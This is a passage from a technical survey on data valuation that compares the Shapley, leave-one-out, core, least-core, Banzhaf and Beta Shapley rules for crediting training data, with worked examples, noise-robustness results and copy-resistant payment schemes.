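Ghorbani and Zou list only the null, symmetry and linearity axioms, and state that any rule satisfying them must be a constant multiple of the Shapley value. Leave-one-out is a counterexample. It satisfies all three axioms, but its scores in the running example (0, 0 and 1) are not a multiple of the Shapley values (1/6, 1/6 and 2/3). Only the efficiency axiom excludes it. Without efficiency, the axioms allow a family of rules called semivalues, including the Banzhaf value.

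### Whether the scores should add up

So the case for the Shapley value over leave-one-out depends on efficiency, which Wang and Jia call the most disputed of the four axioms. They argue that accuracy usually has no direct connection to money, so there is no payout that the scores must add up to. They also argue that many applications, such as finding bad data, need only a ranking, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by a positive constant.

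The second objection is correct about constants, but efficiency sets both the scale and how a unit that works alone compares with one that needs a partner. Suppose document X raises accuracy by 0.4 on its own, and Y and Z raise it by a further 0.6 if both are present.

| Document | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The Shapley value ranks X first, and leave-one-out ranks it last. Someone removing only one document should drop X and keep Y and Z, as the leave-one-out scores indicate. The Shapley ranking is worse for this purpose because it splits the 0.6 between Y and Z.

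Splitting a total is right when the total is money. Suppose an analyst pays $1,200 for a model that depends on three documents, each from a different owner, and the money is to be divided according to how much v falls when each document is removed. If all three documents are necessary, these leave-one-out payments total $3,600. If the three are interchangeable, every payment is zero. The first set of payments could be scaled down to $1,200, but payments of zero can't be scaled up. Jia and colleagues defend efficiency on the ground that a rational group of contributors would expect to distribute everything it had earned.

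This defense works when v is the money to be divided. If v is accuracy, someone first has to decide what each level of accuracy is worth, and the last few percentage points may be worth more than all the rest.

Efficiency is less justified when the goal is explanation. Rozemberczki and colleagues value it because the scores then add up to the model's whole performance, so one can report the fraction each unit accounts for. This is convenient, but the fraction depends partly on convention. In the running example, B accounts for two thirds of the correct answer only if we split every joint effect equally.

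### Whether outcomes should add up

Ghorbani and Zou defend linearity by noting that performance on a test set is usually a sum over test examples. A training example's value for the whole set should therefore be the sum of its values for the individual test examples.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, answer that one can define v from the start as accuracy on the whole test set. The axiom is then unnecessary because there are no separate scores to reconcile.

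Linearity also does not help when the final outcome is not a sum. Suppose the model is now asked who wrote the novel, which it can answer if it has A1 or A2, and is separately asked for that author's home town, which it can answer if it has B. Under average accuracy, A1 and A2 score 1/4 each and B scores 1/2. But a developer may count a success only when both answers are right. The outcome is then the product of the two individual outcomes, as in the running example, and the scores become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Because this product is not a weighted sum of the individual outcomes, linearity does not determine its scores from the scores for each question, and the developer has to compute its Shapley value directly. The same is true of any pass mark, or of a metric such as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

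There are better reasons for linearity than the test set. Jia and colleagues consider data that several applications use, each with its own measure of success. Under a linear rule, one can calculate the payments for each application separately, and each contributor's total is the sum of those payments. Yan and Procaccia's answer does not cover this case, because the buyers may have no common outcome to define. Linearity is also useful when training is random. The Shapley value of the average outcome over random seeds equals the average of the Shapley values for each seed, so the same method works for a single run and for the average over runs.

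*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms still single out the Shapley value if they apply only to v, to v restricted to smaller sets of units, and to sums and differences of these. Linearity therefore need not link the scores for one behavior to the scores for unrelated value functions. In the running example, restricting v to A1 and B leaves the term a1·b, and restricting it to A2 and B leaves a2·b. Subtracting both from v leaves −a1·a2·b. The uniqueness proof needs only these three terms, which come from retraining on subsets of the same three documents.

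The Shapley value also follows without assuming linearity, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a unit's score depend only on its own marginal contributions. A critic of linearity would have to reject this requirement too, which is hard to do for a method meant to measure what each unit adds.

### Equal credit for the original and the copy

Suppose A1 is an original article and A2 is someone else's copy of it. The symmetry axiom gives A1's author and the copier equal credit. Without the copy, A1 and B would each receive 1/2. Adding A2 reduces A1's share to 1/6, so its author loses 1/3. Half of that loss goes to the copier and half to B, which is now the only document without a substitute.

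Symmetry makes sense for predicting how a model would behave, since retraining gives the same result whichever document is the original. It is less convincing as a principle of payment. Jia and colleagues interpret it as requiring that the contributors' names not matter, only how v responds to their data. But a copyright claim depends on which document is the original, and symmetry ignores this.

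A defender can reply that the information is missing from v, so no rule that uses only v could do better. Someone who wants to reward originality can add this information by averaging only over orders in which A1 precedes A2. Three of the six orders remain. B earns the credit in two of them and A1 in one, so the scores become 1/3 for A1, 0 for A2 and 2/3 for B. This version satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null axiom, but not symmetry.

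Paying contributors by the order in which their documents actually arrive would be a mistake. It rewards the first of several copies, which seems fair, but it also gives the entire payment to the last of several necessary contributors, so everyone with an essential document would have a reason to wait. The Shapley value removes that incentive by averaging over all possible orders.

### The core

Yan and Procaccia question the choice of axioms more broadly. Machine-learning researchers had almost all adopted the Shapley value, they argue, although cooperative game theory offers an equally prominent alternative called the *core*. A division of v(N) is in the core if every group of units receives at least what it could produce alone. Writing x_i for unit i's share and setting v(no data) to 0, the conditions are

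sum of x_i over N = v(N)

sum of x_i over S ≥ v(S), for every subset S

In the running example, A1 and B can produce the behavior without A2, so together they must receive at least 1. That leaves nothing for A2. By the same argument, nothing is left for A1, so B gets everything. The Shapley value fails this test because it gives A1 and B a combined 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, which is less than 1.

Yan and Procaccia consider this test essential if the scores are used as payments in a market, since an underpaid group would take its data elsewhere. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) similarly interprets core shares as the prices a developer must pay to keep the data available. Competition explains the result in the running example, because the owners of A1 and A2 undercut each other until their price reaches zero, and the owner of B, who has no competitor, keeps the proceeds.

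The argument is much weaker when nobody can leave. A developer who asks why a model repeats a private address is not bargaining with the documents, and it is little help to learn that A1 and A2 deserve no credit. Leave-one-out already gave that answer, and for a related reason. The units other than i must receive at least v(N without i), so in any core division

x_i ≤ v(N) − v(N without i)

A unit in the core therefore receives at most its leave-one-out score. If these scores add up to less than v(N), as they do for interchangeable copies, the core is empty.

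*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) shows that, for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the core is non-empty exactly when some unit has a veto, meaning that the behavior never occurs without it. B has a veto in the running example. Adding a second copy of B would remove that veto, and then no division would satisfy every group. Vetoes are probably rare in large training sets, where many documents repeat the same facts.

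Credit is easier to divide when data is complementary. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) note in *Seeing Through Distractions* that if no pair of units is redundant in any context, the core is non-empty and contains the Shapley value. Yan and Procaccia point out that supervised learning usually has diminishing returns instead, and in their experiments the approximate Shapley values were not close to meeting the groups' demands. The core and the Shapley value can also agree when there are very many contributors. Aumann and Shapley (1970) proved in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* that with a continuum of tiny players, the core contains only the Shapley value. But their theorem assumes constant returns to scale, which model training lacks, since doubling the training data does not double a model's accuracy.

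Yan and Procaccia also cite behavioral studies in which the core predicted how people divided payments in markets, while the Shapley value had weaker support. These studies are some evidence of what bargainers will accept, though people may accept a market price without thinking it fair.

### The least core

When the core is empty, one can look for the division that comes closest. The *least core* allows every group to fall short of what it could produce by up to ε, and makes ε as small as possible:

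sum of x_i over S ≥ v(S) − ε, for every subset S

Any one of k copies can produce the behavior alone, so each must receive at least 1 − ε. The shares add up to 1, so k·(1 − ε) is at most 1, and the smallest possible ε is 1 − 1/k. At that ε, every copy receives exactly 1/k, the same as under the Shapley value.

The solution is often not unique. If k units are all necessary, no smaller group can produce anything, so the core contains every division of 1 into non-negative shares, including one that gives a single unit everything. Yan and Procaccia choose the division with the smallest sum of squares, which they call the *egalitarian* least core and which gives each necessary unit 1/k. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, allow ε to be negative, so that every group smaller than the full set must receive a surplus, and they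 make that surplus as large as possible. This also gives each necessary unit 1/k, without a tie-breaking rule.

The egalitarian least core satisfies the null, symmetry and efficiency axioms but not linearity. Suppose answering one question requires documents B and X, answering another requires B and Y, and v counts the correct answers. Applied to each question separately, the rule gives 1/2 to each of the two documents required, for totals of 1 for B and 1/2 each for X and Y, which are also the Shapley values. Applied to both questions together, it gives every document 2/3, because equal shares give every group at least what it produces alone and have the smallest sum of squares. B therefore gets no more than X, although B is necessary for both answers. The example also contradicts Yan and Procaccia's remark that the egalitarian least core and the Shapley value coincide when joining forces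 always helps, since no document here is redundant.

The least core can also be sensitive to a few mistakes about v. Harris and colleagues, who want to pay the creators of web pages that a model uses in its answers, give an example in which a group of pages is split into two halves. Only the first half can produce the result by itself, and the smallest possible ε is 0. If someone wrongly believes that the second half can too, ε rises to 1/2, because two separate groups are now each owed the whole amount. With 20 pages, this error affects only about one subset in a thousand. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core* repeated Yan and Procaccia's data-valuation experiments and concluded that the sampled least core depends too much on the details of the learning problem to be easy to apply.

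### Harm that the average hides

Protecting groups has one advantage even when no money is involved. Kera and colleagues describe a game with four useful players, who add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, who add 5 each. A coalition earns a further 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor. Training data could behave similarly if either of two documents with the same false statement were enough to spoil an answer that needed four other documents.

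All six players together produce 50, and removing both distractors would raise this to 100. But each distractor has a Shapley value of +3, because it adds 5 in all 720 orders and destroys the bonus in only 24 of them. Leave-one-out also gives each distractor a positive score, +5, because removing one loses its 5 while the other still blocks the bonus.

The least core accounts for what the four useful players could do alone. They could produce 100 and the two distractors 10, but there is only 50 to share, so the smallest possible ε is 30. The useful players must then receive 70, which leaves −20 for the distractors. How the −20 is split depends on the tie-breaking rule. The egalitarian rule gives each distractor −10, whereas a standard solver with no tie-breaking rule returned +5 for one and −25 for the other.

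Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar difference in image classifiers when dividing credit among parts of an image instead of training examples. In one experiment, they put a red marker on every dog picture and some cat pictures, so the classifier learned to associate the marker with dogs. They found that the Shapley value often gave more credit than the least core did to features that lowered the correct class's score on the complete image. Such features can raise that score when little else of the image is visible, and the Shapley value gives those cases as much weight as cases where nearly all of the image is visible.

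## The Banzhaf value and other averages of marginal contributions

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. This follows from the efficiency axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the whole result. Without that axiom, the sizes can be weighted differently. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, characterized all the rules that dropping the axiom allows. They wanted to measure what a player could expect from having a particular role in a game, not to divide a total fairly, so their scores did not need to add up to the total.

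### Semivalues

A *semivalue* is a weighted average of a unit's marginal contributions in which each weight depends only on the size of the subset:

φ_i = sum over all subsets S without i of p_s · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of units in S. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all subsets of the other units.

Dubey and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of n units, the semivalues are exactly the rules with four properties. The first two are linearity and symmetry. The third is *monotonicity*, which means that no unit scores below zero if adding data never lowers v. The fourth is that each unit scores its own fixed amount if v is additive. Together these properties imply the null-unit axiom. Linearity and symmetry determine every score once we know what the rule gives each member of a product of k units, for k from 1 to n, so there are only n numbers to choose.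 These correspond to one weight for each subset size.

Machine-learning versions of the theorem, including the one in Wang and Jia's paper, often omit monotonicity, which allows some weights to be negative. For example, a rule for two units could double a unit's contribution when added to the other unit, then subtract its contribution when added to no data. If the units are interchangeable copies, where the first raises v by 1 and the second adds nothing, each would score 2·0 − 1 = −1, although neither ever lowers v.

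Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both semivalues, and the Shapley value is the only efficient one. More generally, *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proves that two semivalues are identical if their scores have the same total for every v, so choosing a semivalue amounts to choosing what the scores should add up to.

### Weighting every subset equally

The *Banzhaf value* gives the same weight to every subset of the other units:

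φ_i = (1/2^(n−1)) · sum over all subsets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Lionel Penrose introduced the Banzhaf value in 1946 to measure voting power, and John Banzhaf and James Coleman each reinvented it later. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's Banzhaf value is the probability that their vote decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

In the running example, each document can join four subsets of the other two. A1 and A2 each change the outcome in one of them, so each scores 1/4. B changes the outcome in three, so it scores 3/4. The scores add up to 5/4, although the result to be explained is 1.

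The expansion v = a1·b + a2·b − a1·a2·b gives the same numbers. If T is the set of examples in a term, each member of T gets the term's coefficient divided by 2^(|T|−1), because the other members are all present in 1/2^(|T|−1) of the subsets. A1 scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and B scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The Banzhaf value satisfies the null, symmetry and linearity axioms but not efficiency, so the scores can add up to too little or too much. In the ridge model with four copies of one observation, each copy has a Banzhaf value of 0.1625, and the four add up to 0.65 instead of 0.8. With ten interchangeable copies that each suffice for a behavior, each copy scores 1/512, for a total of about 0.02. Rescaling the scores to add up correctly would break linearity, because the scaling factor depends on the value function.

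### Merging two units

*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) replaced efficiency with a condition on merging. If units i and j become a single unit, so that every training subset contains both or neither, the merged unit's score must equal the sum of their separate scores.

To see why the Banzhaf value satisfies it, take any subset S of the remaining units. The two units' contributions in this context, each averaged over whether the other unit is present, are

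½·[v(S with i) − v(S) + v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)]

½·[v(S with j) − v(S) + v(S with i and j) − v(S with i)]

When we add the two lines, the outcomes with only one of the units cancel, leaving v(S with i and j) − v(S), the marginal contribution of the merged unit.

The other rules lack this property, as the running example shows.

| Rule | A1 and A2, separate total | A1 and A2, merged | A1 and B, separate total | A1 and B, merged |
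|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Merging can replace efficiency in the uniqueness proof. Let m_k be the score of each member in a product of k units. Merging two members leaves a product of k − 1 units, so m_(k−1) = 2·m_k. A unit that produces the behavior alone scores 1, so m_k is 1/2^(k−1). Linearity then determines the scores for every v. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2012) later showed that Lehrer did not need to assume symmetry.

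The condition makes the Banzhaf value convenient when it is unclear whether two documents should count as one, but it applies to only one merger at a time. When A1 and A2 merge, B's score falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Merging the combined document with B then gives a score of 1, although the three original scores add up to 5/4.

### The marginal curve

All these rules can be computed from one curve, the *marginal curve* g_i(t). It is unit i's expected marginal contribution when each other unit is included in the training data independently with probability t. At t = 1, all the other data is present, so g_i(1) is the leave-one-out score. At t = 1/2, every subset of the other units is equally likely, so g_i(1/2) is the Banzhaf value.

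The Shapley value is the area under the curve between 0 and 1. If every unit arrives at an independent random time, uniform between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely. When i arrives at time t, each other unit has already arrived with probability t, so i's expected credit is g_i(t). Averaging g_i(t) over i's arrival time gives the area.

Dubey and colleagues' main theorem extends this to other semivalues. It covers rules that apply to any number of units and whose scores stay the same when a null unit is added. Every such rule averages the marginal curve over some probability distribution on t that does not depend on v, and each distribution gives a different rule. The distribution puts all its weight on t = 1 for leave-one-out and on t = 1/2 for the Banzhaf value, and it is uniform for the Shapley value.

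In the running example, A1 contributes 1 when B is present and A2 is absent, which has probability t(1 − t). B contributes 1 when at least one of A1 and A2 is present, which has probability 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t².

| | A1 or A2 | B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal curve | t(1 − t) | 2t − t² |
| Leave-one-out: height at t = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value: height at t = 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value: area | 1/6 | 2/3 |

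A1's curve starts at 0 because A1 is useless without B, and it ends at 0 because A2 makes A1 redundant. B's curve rises throughout because a larger dataset is more likely to include a statement of fact A.

For large datasets, the Banzhaf value in effect measures the average result of adding a unit to a random half of the other data. With 1,000 other units, about 95% of all subsets contain between 469 and 531 of them. This is a good place to measure if the curve is high there. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on random subsets of a poisoned dataset and recorded the score for the wrong label on one test image. Removing up to half the data at random made no difference, and the score rose from near zero to near one between 10% and 50% of the data. Leave-one-out would miss this effect, and the Banzhaf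 value would measure only at the edge of the range. Lin and colleagues could not know the range in advance, so in most experiments they averaged over t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

### Equal scores for copies and necessary units

If k units are all necessary for a behavior, each one contributes only when the other k − 1 are present, so its marginal curve is t^(k−1). If any one of k copies is sufficient, a copy contributes only when the other k − 1 are absent, so its curve is (1 − t)^(k−1). The two curves are mirror images around t = 1/2, so they have the same height there, 1/2^(k−1), and the same area under them, 1/k.

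The Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, therefore doesn't distinguish a copy from a necessary unit, and neither does any other average that weights t and 1 − t equally. This is a serious limitation for anyone planning to remove a unit, because removing a necessary unit eliminates the behavior, while removing one copy leaves it in place.

Mixed cases can be just as ambiguous. Suppose we replace the three documents of the running example so that B states both the name of the novel's author and the author's home town, A1 states only the name, and A2 states only the home town. The model answers correctly if it has either B or both A1 and A2. B contributes unless A1 and A2 are both present, so its curve is 1 − t². A1 contributes when A2 is present and B is absent, so its curve is again t(1 − t).

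| | Original documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (A1, A2, B) | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Banzhaf values (A1, A2, B) | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 |
| Effect of removing B | 1 | 0 |

Under both rules, each document has the same score in the two datasets, even though B is indispensable only in the original.

### Beta Shapley

*Beta Shapley* is a family of semivalues that averages the marginal curve with weights proportional to

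t^(β−1) · (1 − t)^(α−1)

where Kwon and Zou leave the choice of the two positive numbers α and β to the user. Setting both to 1 gives the Shapley value. A larger α moves the weight toward t = 0 and small subsets, while a larger β moves it toward t = 1 and leave-one-out. If α and β are equal and very large, nearly all the weight is close to t = 1/2, and the scores approach the Banzhaf value.

In Beta(16,1), where α = 16 and β = 1, the average t is 1/17, so in a dataset of 200 examples a unit joins about 12 others on average.

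| Rule | A1 or A2 | B | One of three copies | One of three necessary units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta(1,16) | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unequal weights distinguish copies from necessary units, but which of the two scores higher depends on the weights chosen. Beta(16,1) gives most weight to what a unit contributes when few other units are present, so it scores copies highly and gives almost no credit to necessary units.

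Kwon and Zou favor small subsets because sampling noise tends to obscure an example's contribution more in large ones. They treat the training set as a random sample and analyze how much an example's average contribution at a given subset size would vary from one sample to another. The variance grows roughly with the square of the subset size, while the contribution itself usually shrinks. Their proof covers only subset sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of the dataset size, but in their simulations the signal-to-noise ratio also generally fell as subset size increased.

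They also flipped the labels of 10% of the examples in classification datasets of 200 examples. Correctly labeled and mislabeled examples made clearly different contributions to small subsets, but for subsets of more than about 150 examples, the confidence bands for the two groups overlapped in all four datasets they plotted. However, training on subsets of only one or two examples often fails altogether.

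The best weighting depended on the task. In tests on 15 datasets, Beta(16,1) was most often the best rule for finding mislabeled examples, choosing a subsample and deciding which examples to add first. The plain Shapley value did best for deciding which examples to remove. Kwon and Zou explain that removal starts from the full dataset, so contributions to large subsets matter more. But those contributions are also the smallest and the hardest to tell apart.

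### The safety margin

In their main experiments, Kwon and Zou used logistic regression, which gives the same model each time. Neural network training is random, so Wang and Jia asked which semivalue best preserves the ranking of units when the measured values of v contain errors.

They consider pairs of units in which i is clearly better than j, meaning that at every subset size, adding i gives an outcome at least τ higher on average than adding j does. The *safety margin* of a rule is the size of the smallest set of errors that could make the rule stop ranking i above j, in the worst case over such pairs and value functions. The size of a set of errors is the square root of the sum of their squares over all 2^n subsets.

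| Rule | Safety margin according to Wang and Jia | With 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley value | τ·(n − 1)/√(sum over s from 0 to n − 2 of 1/C(n − 2, s)) | about 13τ |
| Banzhaf value | τ·2^(n/2 − 1) | 512τ |

Here C(n − 2, s) is the number of subsets of size s among n − 2 units. All three formulas are too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out, for example, lowering one outcome by τ/2 and raising another by τ/2 produces a tie, and these two errors have a combined size of τ/√2. The correction does not affect the comparison because it is the same for every rule.

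The reason for the ranking is visible in the difference between two scores:

φ_i − φ_j = sum over all S without i and j of f(S) · [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

with f(S) = p_s + p_(s+1). To reverse the order with the smallest possible errors, an adversary would concentrate them where f is largest. Under leave-one-out, f is zero for every subset except the one that contains all the other units, so errors in just two outcomes suffice. Under the Banzhaf value, f is the same for all 2^(n−2) subsets, and the adversary has no weak point to attack.

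The safety margin is proportional to the sum of f divided by the square root of the sum of f². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most √(2^(n−2)) = 2^(n/2 − 1), with equality exactly when f is constant. Uniform weights make f constant. So do weights that alternate between two values for odd and even subset sizes, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them. With four or more units, no such alternating rule is an average of the marginal curve, so the Banzhaf value is the only one of those averages with the largest margin.

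### Training on the same subsets again

Wang and Jia also measured stability directly. They took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs, and gave 10% of them wrong labels. For each rule, they sampled 50,000 training subsets and trained a neural network on each five times, with different random seeds. This gave five versions of every score that differed only because of training randomness.

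| Rule | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.856 |

An image's rank by leave-one-out or the Shapley value in one run was almost unrelated to its rank in the next. For any cutoff up to 50%, fewer than a tenth of the images that either method ranked at the top stayed there in all five runs, and the same was true at the bottom.

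This is strong evidence about the practical procedures but weaker evidence about the rules, because the estimates used very different amounts of data per image. The Banzhaf estimator compares all the models trained with an image to all those trained without it, so all 50,000 subsets contribute to every image's score. The Shapley estimator adds images one at a time in random order, and 50,000 subsets are enough for only about 25 orders of 2,000 images, so each Shapley score averaged roughly 25 noisy differences. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators as well as the rules.

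Agreement between these runs also does not show that the estimates were accurate. All five used the same sampled subsets, so an unrepresentative sample would introduce error into all of them and make them agree more.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The safety margin concerns the worst possible errors, and Wang and Jia concede that this may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. This matters less than one might expect, because the same ratio also applies to some random errors. If the errors are independent with equal variance for every subset, and i's lead over j is the same at every subset size, the ratio determines how likely noise is to reverse their order.

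Assuming that i leads j at every subset size is more restrictive. B and A1 do not meet this condition in the running example, because neither has any effect when no other document is present. The guarantee therefore does not cover the one comparison of interest there, and leave-one-out is the more robust rule for it.

B's leave-one-out score is 1 higher than A1's, and this difference depends on two measured outcomes. B's Banzhaf value is only 1/2 higher, and this difference depends on four outcomes, each with weight 1/2. If every outcome has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5, leave-one-out wrongly ranks A1 above B about 8% of the time, and the Banzhaf value does so about 16% of the time. The Banzhaf value is wrong more often because it includes a comparison in which the two documents do not differ, and that comparison adds only noise.

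This example shows that the most robust rule depends on where the units differ. It does not justify using leave-one-out on large datasets, where removing one example usually has a tiny effect. Uniform weights are sensible for someone who doesn't know where the units differ, but the marginal curves in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggest that the differences can be concentrated in a narrow range.

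### Weighted Banzhaf values

A *weighted Banzhaf value* is the height of the marginal curve at a chosen t, which need not be 1/2. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), Li and Yu challenged the assumption about noise and asked which t is best when the size of the errors depends on which units are present.

Their noise model gives every unit the same three numbers: a variance factor x when the unit is absent, a variance factor y when it is present, and a covariance factor c between the two. The variance of the measured outcome for a subset of s units is then x^(n−s)·y^s. If c is smaller than both x and y, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value at

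t* = (x − c)/(x + y − 2c)

When x = y, t* is 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If outcomes become noisier as the data grows, smaller subsets are more reliable and t* is below 1/2. For example, x = 1, y = 3 and c = 0 give t* = 1/4.

"Most robust" has a narrower meaning here than for the safety margin. Li and Yu minimize the uncertainty that noise adds to the whole list of scores, without considering how far apart the true scores are. A t that gives precise but nearly equal scores could therefore rate well by their criterion.

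To test the formula on real training noise, they used datasets of ten training examples, small enough to compute the scores exactly. The estimated t* was about 0.53 for both datasets they report, and the predicted rules gave the most consistent rankings. These values are so close to 1/2 that the test provides little evidence against the ordinary Banzhaf value.

The results for larger datasets are a stronger challenge. Li and Yu tried values of t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and compared the rankings from ten random seeds. The t that gave the most consistent rankings differed from 1/2 on 19 of the 20 datasets in their table. It was lower on 16 and higher on three, and ranged from 0 to 0.85.

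| Dataset | Best t | Rank correlation at best t | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| covertype | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

This comparison is biased toward the weighted values, because Li and Yu chose the best of 21 settings after seeing the results. Some of the improvements, including the one for covertype, are too small to mean much. But a difference like the one for gas is hard to attribute to this selection, so the Banzhaf value is not the most stable semivalue in every case. Their noise model is too simple to predict the best t for datasets of this size, and they leave that problem open.

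A ranking can be stable without being useful. Ranking documents alphabetically, for example, would give a correlation of 1 between runs but no information about the model. Li and Yu tested usefulness separately by flipping 20% of the labels and checking whether low scores identified the flipped ones. On each of the 20 datasets, the value of t that gave the most consistent rankings differed from the one that was best at finding these errors. On the 2dplanes dataset, the Banzhaf rankings were far more consistent than the Shapley rankings, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.26, but the Shapley value was better at finding the wrong labels, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.41 against 0.35.

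## How copies, units and the chosen outcome change the scores

All of these rules take the list of units and the value function as given. Someone has to choose both, and contributors can change the list by submitting a document twice or splitting it in two.

### Submitting copies

Suppose the test question is who wrote the novel, and two providers each submit one document that states the answer. Each provider has Shapley and Banzhaf values of 1/2. Now suppose the first provider submits k copies instead of one. All k + 1 documents are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(k + 1), and the first provider's total rises to k/(k + 1). Each document's Banzhaf value is 1/2^k, so the first provider's Banzhaf total is k/2^k, which is still 1/2 for two copies and falls with every further copy.

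The marginal curve explains the difference. Let g(t) be the curve of the provider's original document. If a copy adds nothing when another copy is present, each of k copies has the curve (1 − t)^(k−1)·g(t). The provider's Shapley total is therefore the area under

k·(1 − t)^(k−1)·g(t)

The factor in front of g(t) integrates to 1 for every k but shifts toward t = 0 as k grows, so copying a document gives more weight to what it adds to small subsets. The Banzhaf total is g(1/2) multiplied by k/2^(k−1), a factor that equals 1 for one or two copies and then shrinks toward zero.

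Copying a document raises its owner's total Shapley value only if the document is more useful in small subsets than in large ones. In the running example, A1 is useless without B, so its owner gains nothing from copying it.

| Copies from the first provider | Shapley total, author question | Banzhaf total, author question | Shapley total, A1 in the running example | Banzhaf total, A1 in the running example |
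|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Copying can still hurt a competitor. When A1's owner submits a second copy in the running example, the owner's Shapley total stays at 1/6, but A2's score drops from 1/6 to 1/12 and B's rises by 1/12.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule *replication robust* if nobody can raise their total by copying. Its results assume that a copy adds nothing once another copy is present, and that v is *submodular*, meaning that no two units are complementary in any context. Then a copier's Shapley total never falls as they add copies, and it approaches what their data achieves alone. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are both robust. Leave-one-out is robust because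 a single copy reduces the original's score to zero, even if someone else submitted the copy.

The Shapley totals in the running example fall instead of rising because the example is not submodular. The Banzhaf result holds under weaker assumptions than Han and colleagues use. It follows from the formula above whenever copies add nothing and g(1/2) is not negative.

Han and colleagues tested the conditions by training neural networks on pooled data from a few providers, using one dataset of forest types and two of images. A provider's average contribution fell as more providers joined, and copies added almost nothing once the original was present. As one provider added more copies, its share of all payments rose under the Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value. The providers held thousands of varied examples and the outcome was overall accuracy, so the results could differ for a behavior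 that requires two particular facts.

Robustness also depends on what happens to any money left over after each document is paid its score. In the author question, all k + 1 documents have equal scores under any symmetric rule. If a buyer divides a fixed sum in proportion to Banzhaf values, the copier therefore receives k/(k + 1) of it, the same share as under the Shapley value.

### Payments that discourage copying

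Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market for features, such as a shop's record of its foot traffic, that buyers use to make forecasts. To discourage copying, they multiply each feature's Shapley value by

exp(−λ · total similarity to all other features)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 only for identical features. With λ = ln 2, each identical feature halves the payment. Copying once then doubles the number of payments but at least halves each of them, so the seller gains nothing. The guarantee holds up to a small sampling error, and it assumes that duplicated features do not change the model's accuracy. That assumption is less safe for training examples. In the ridge model, a second copy of an observation raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67.

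The penalty also reduces payments to honest sellers. Two sellers who happen to offer the same feature would each receive 1/4 instead of 1/2, leaving half the revenue unpaid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and be robust to copying. In the author question, full payment for two identical documents means 1/2 each. With three, it means 1/3 each, and a market with no record of who owns them must pay 2/3 to whoever submitted two.

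Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley" value, which gives each small subset no more weight than a middle-sized one, leaves the other weights unchanged, and pays out less than the full amount. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market in which every participant brings a prediction task as well as training data. Payments depend on how much the participant's own task improves and how much their data helps with the other participants' tasks.

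### Splitting a document

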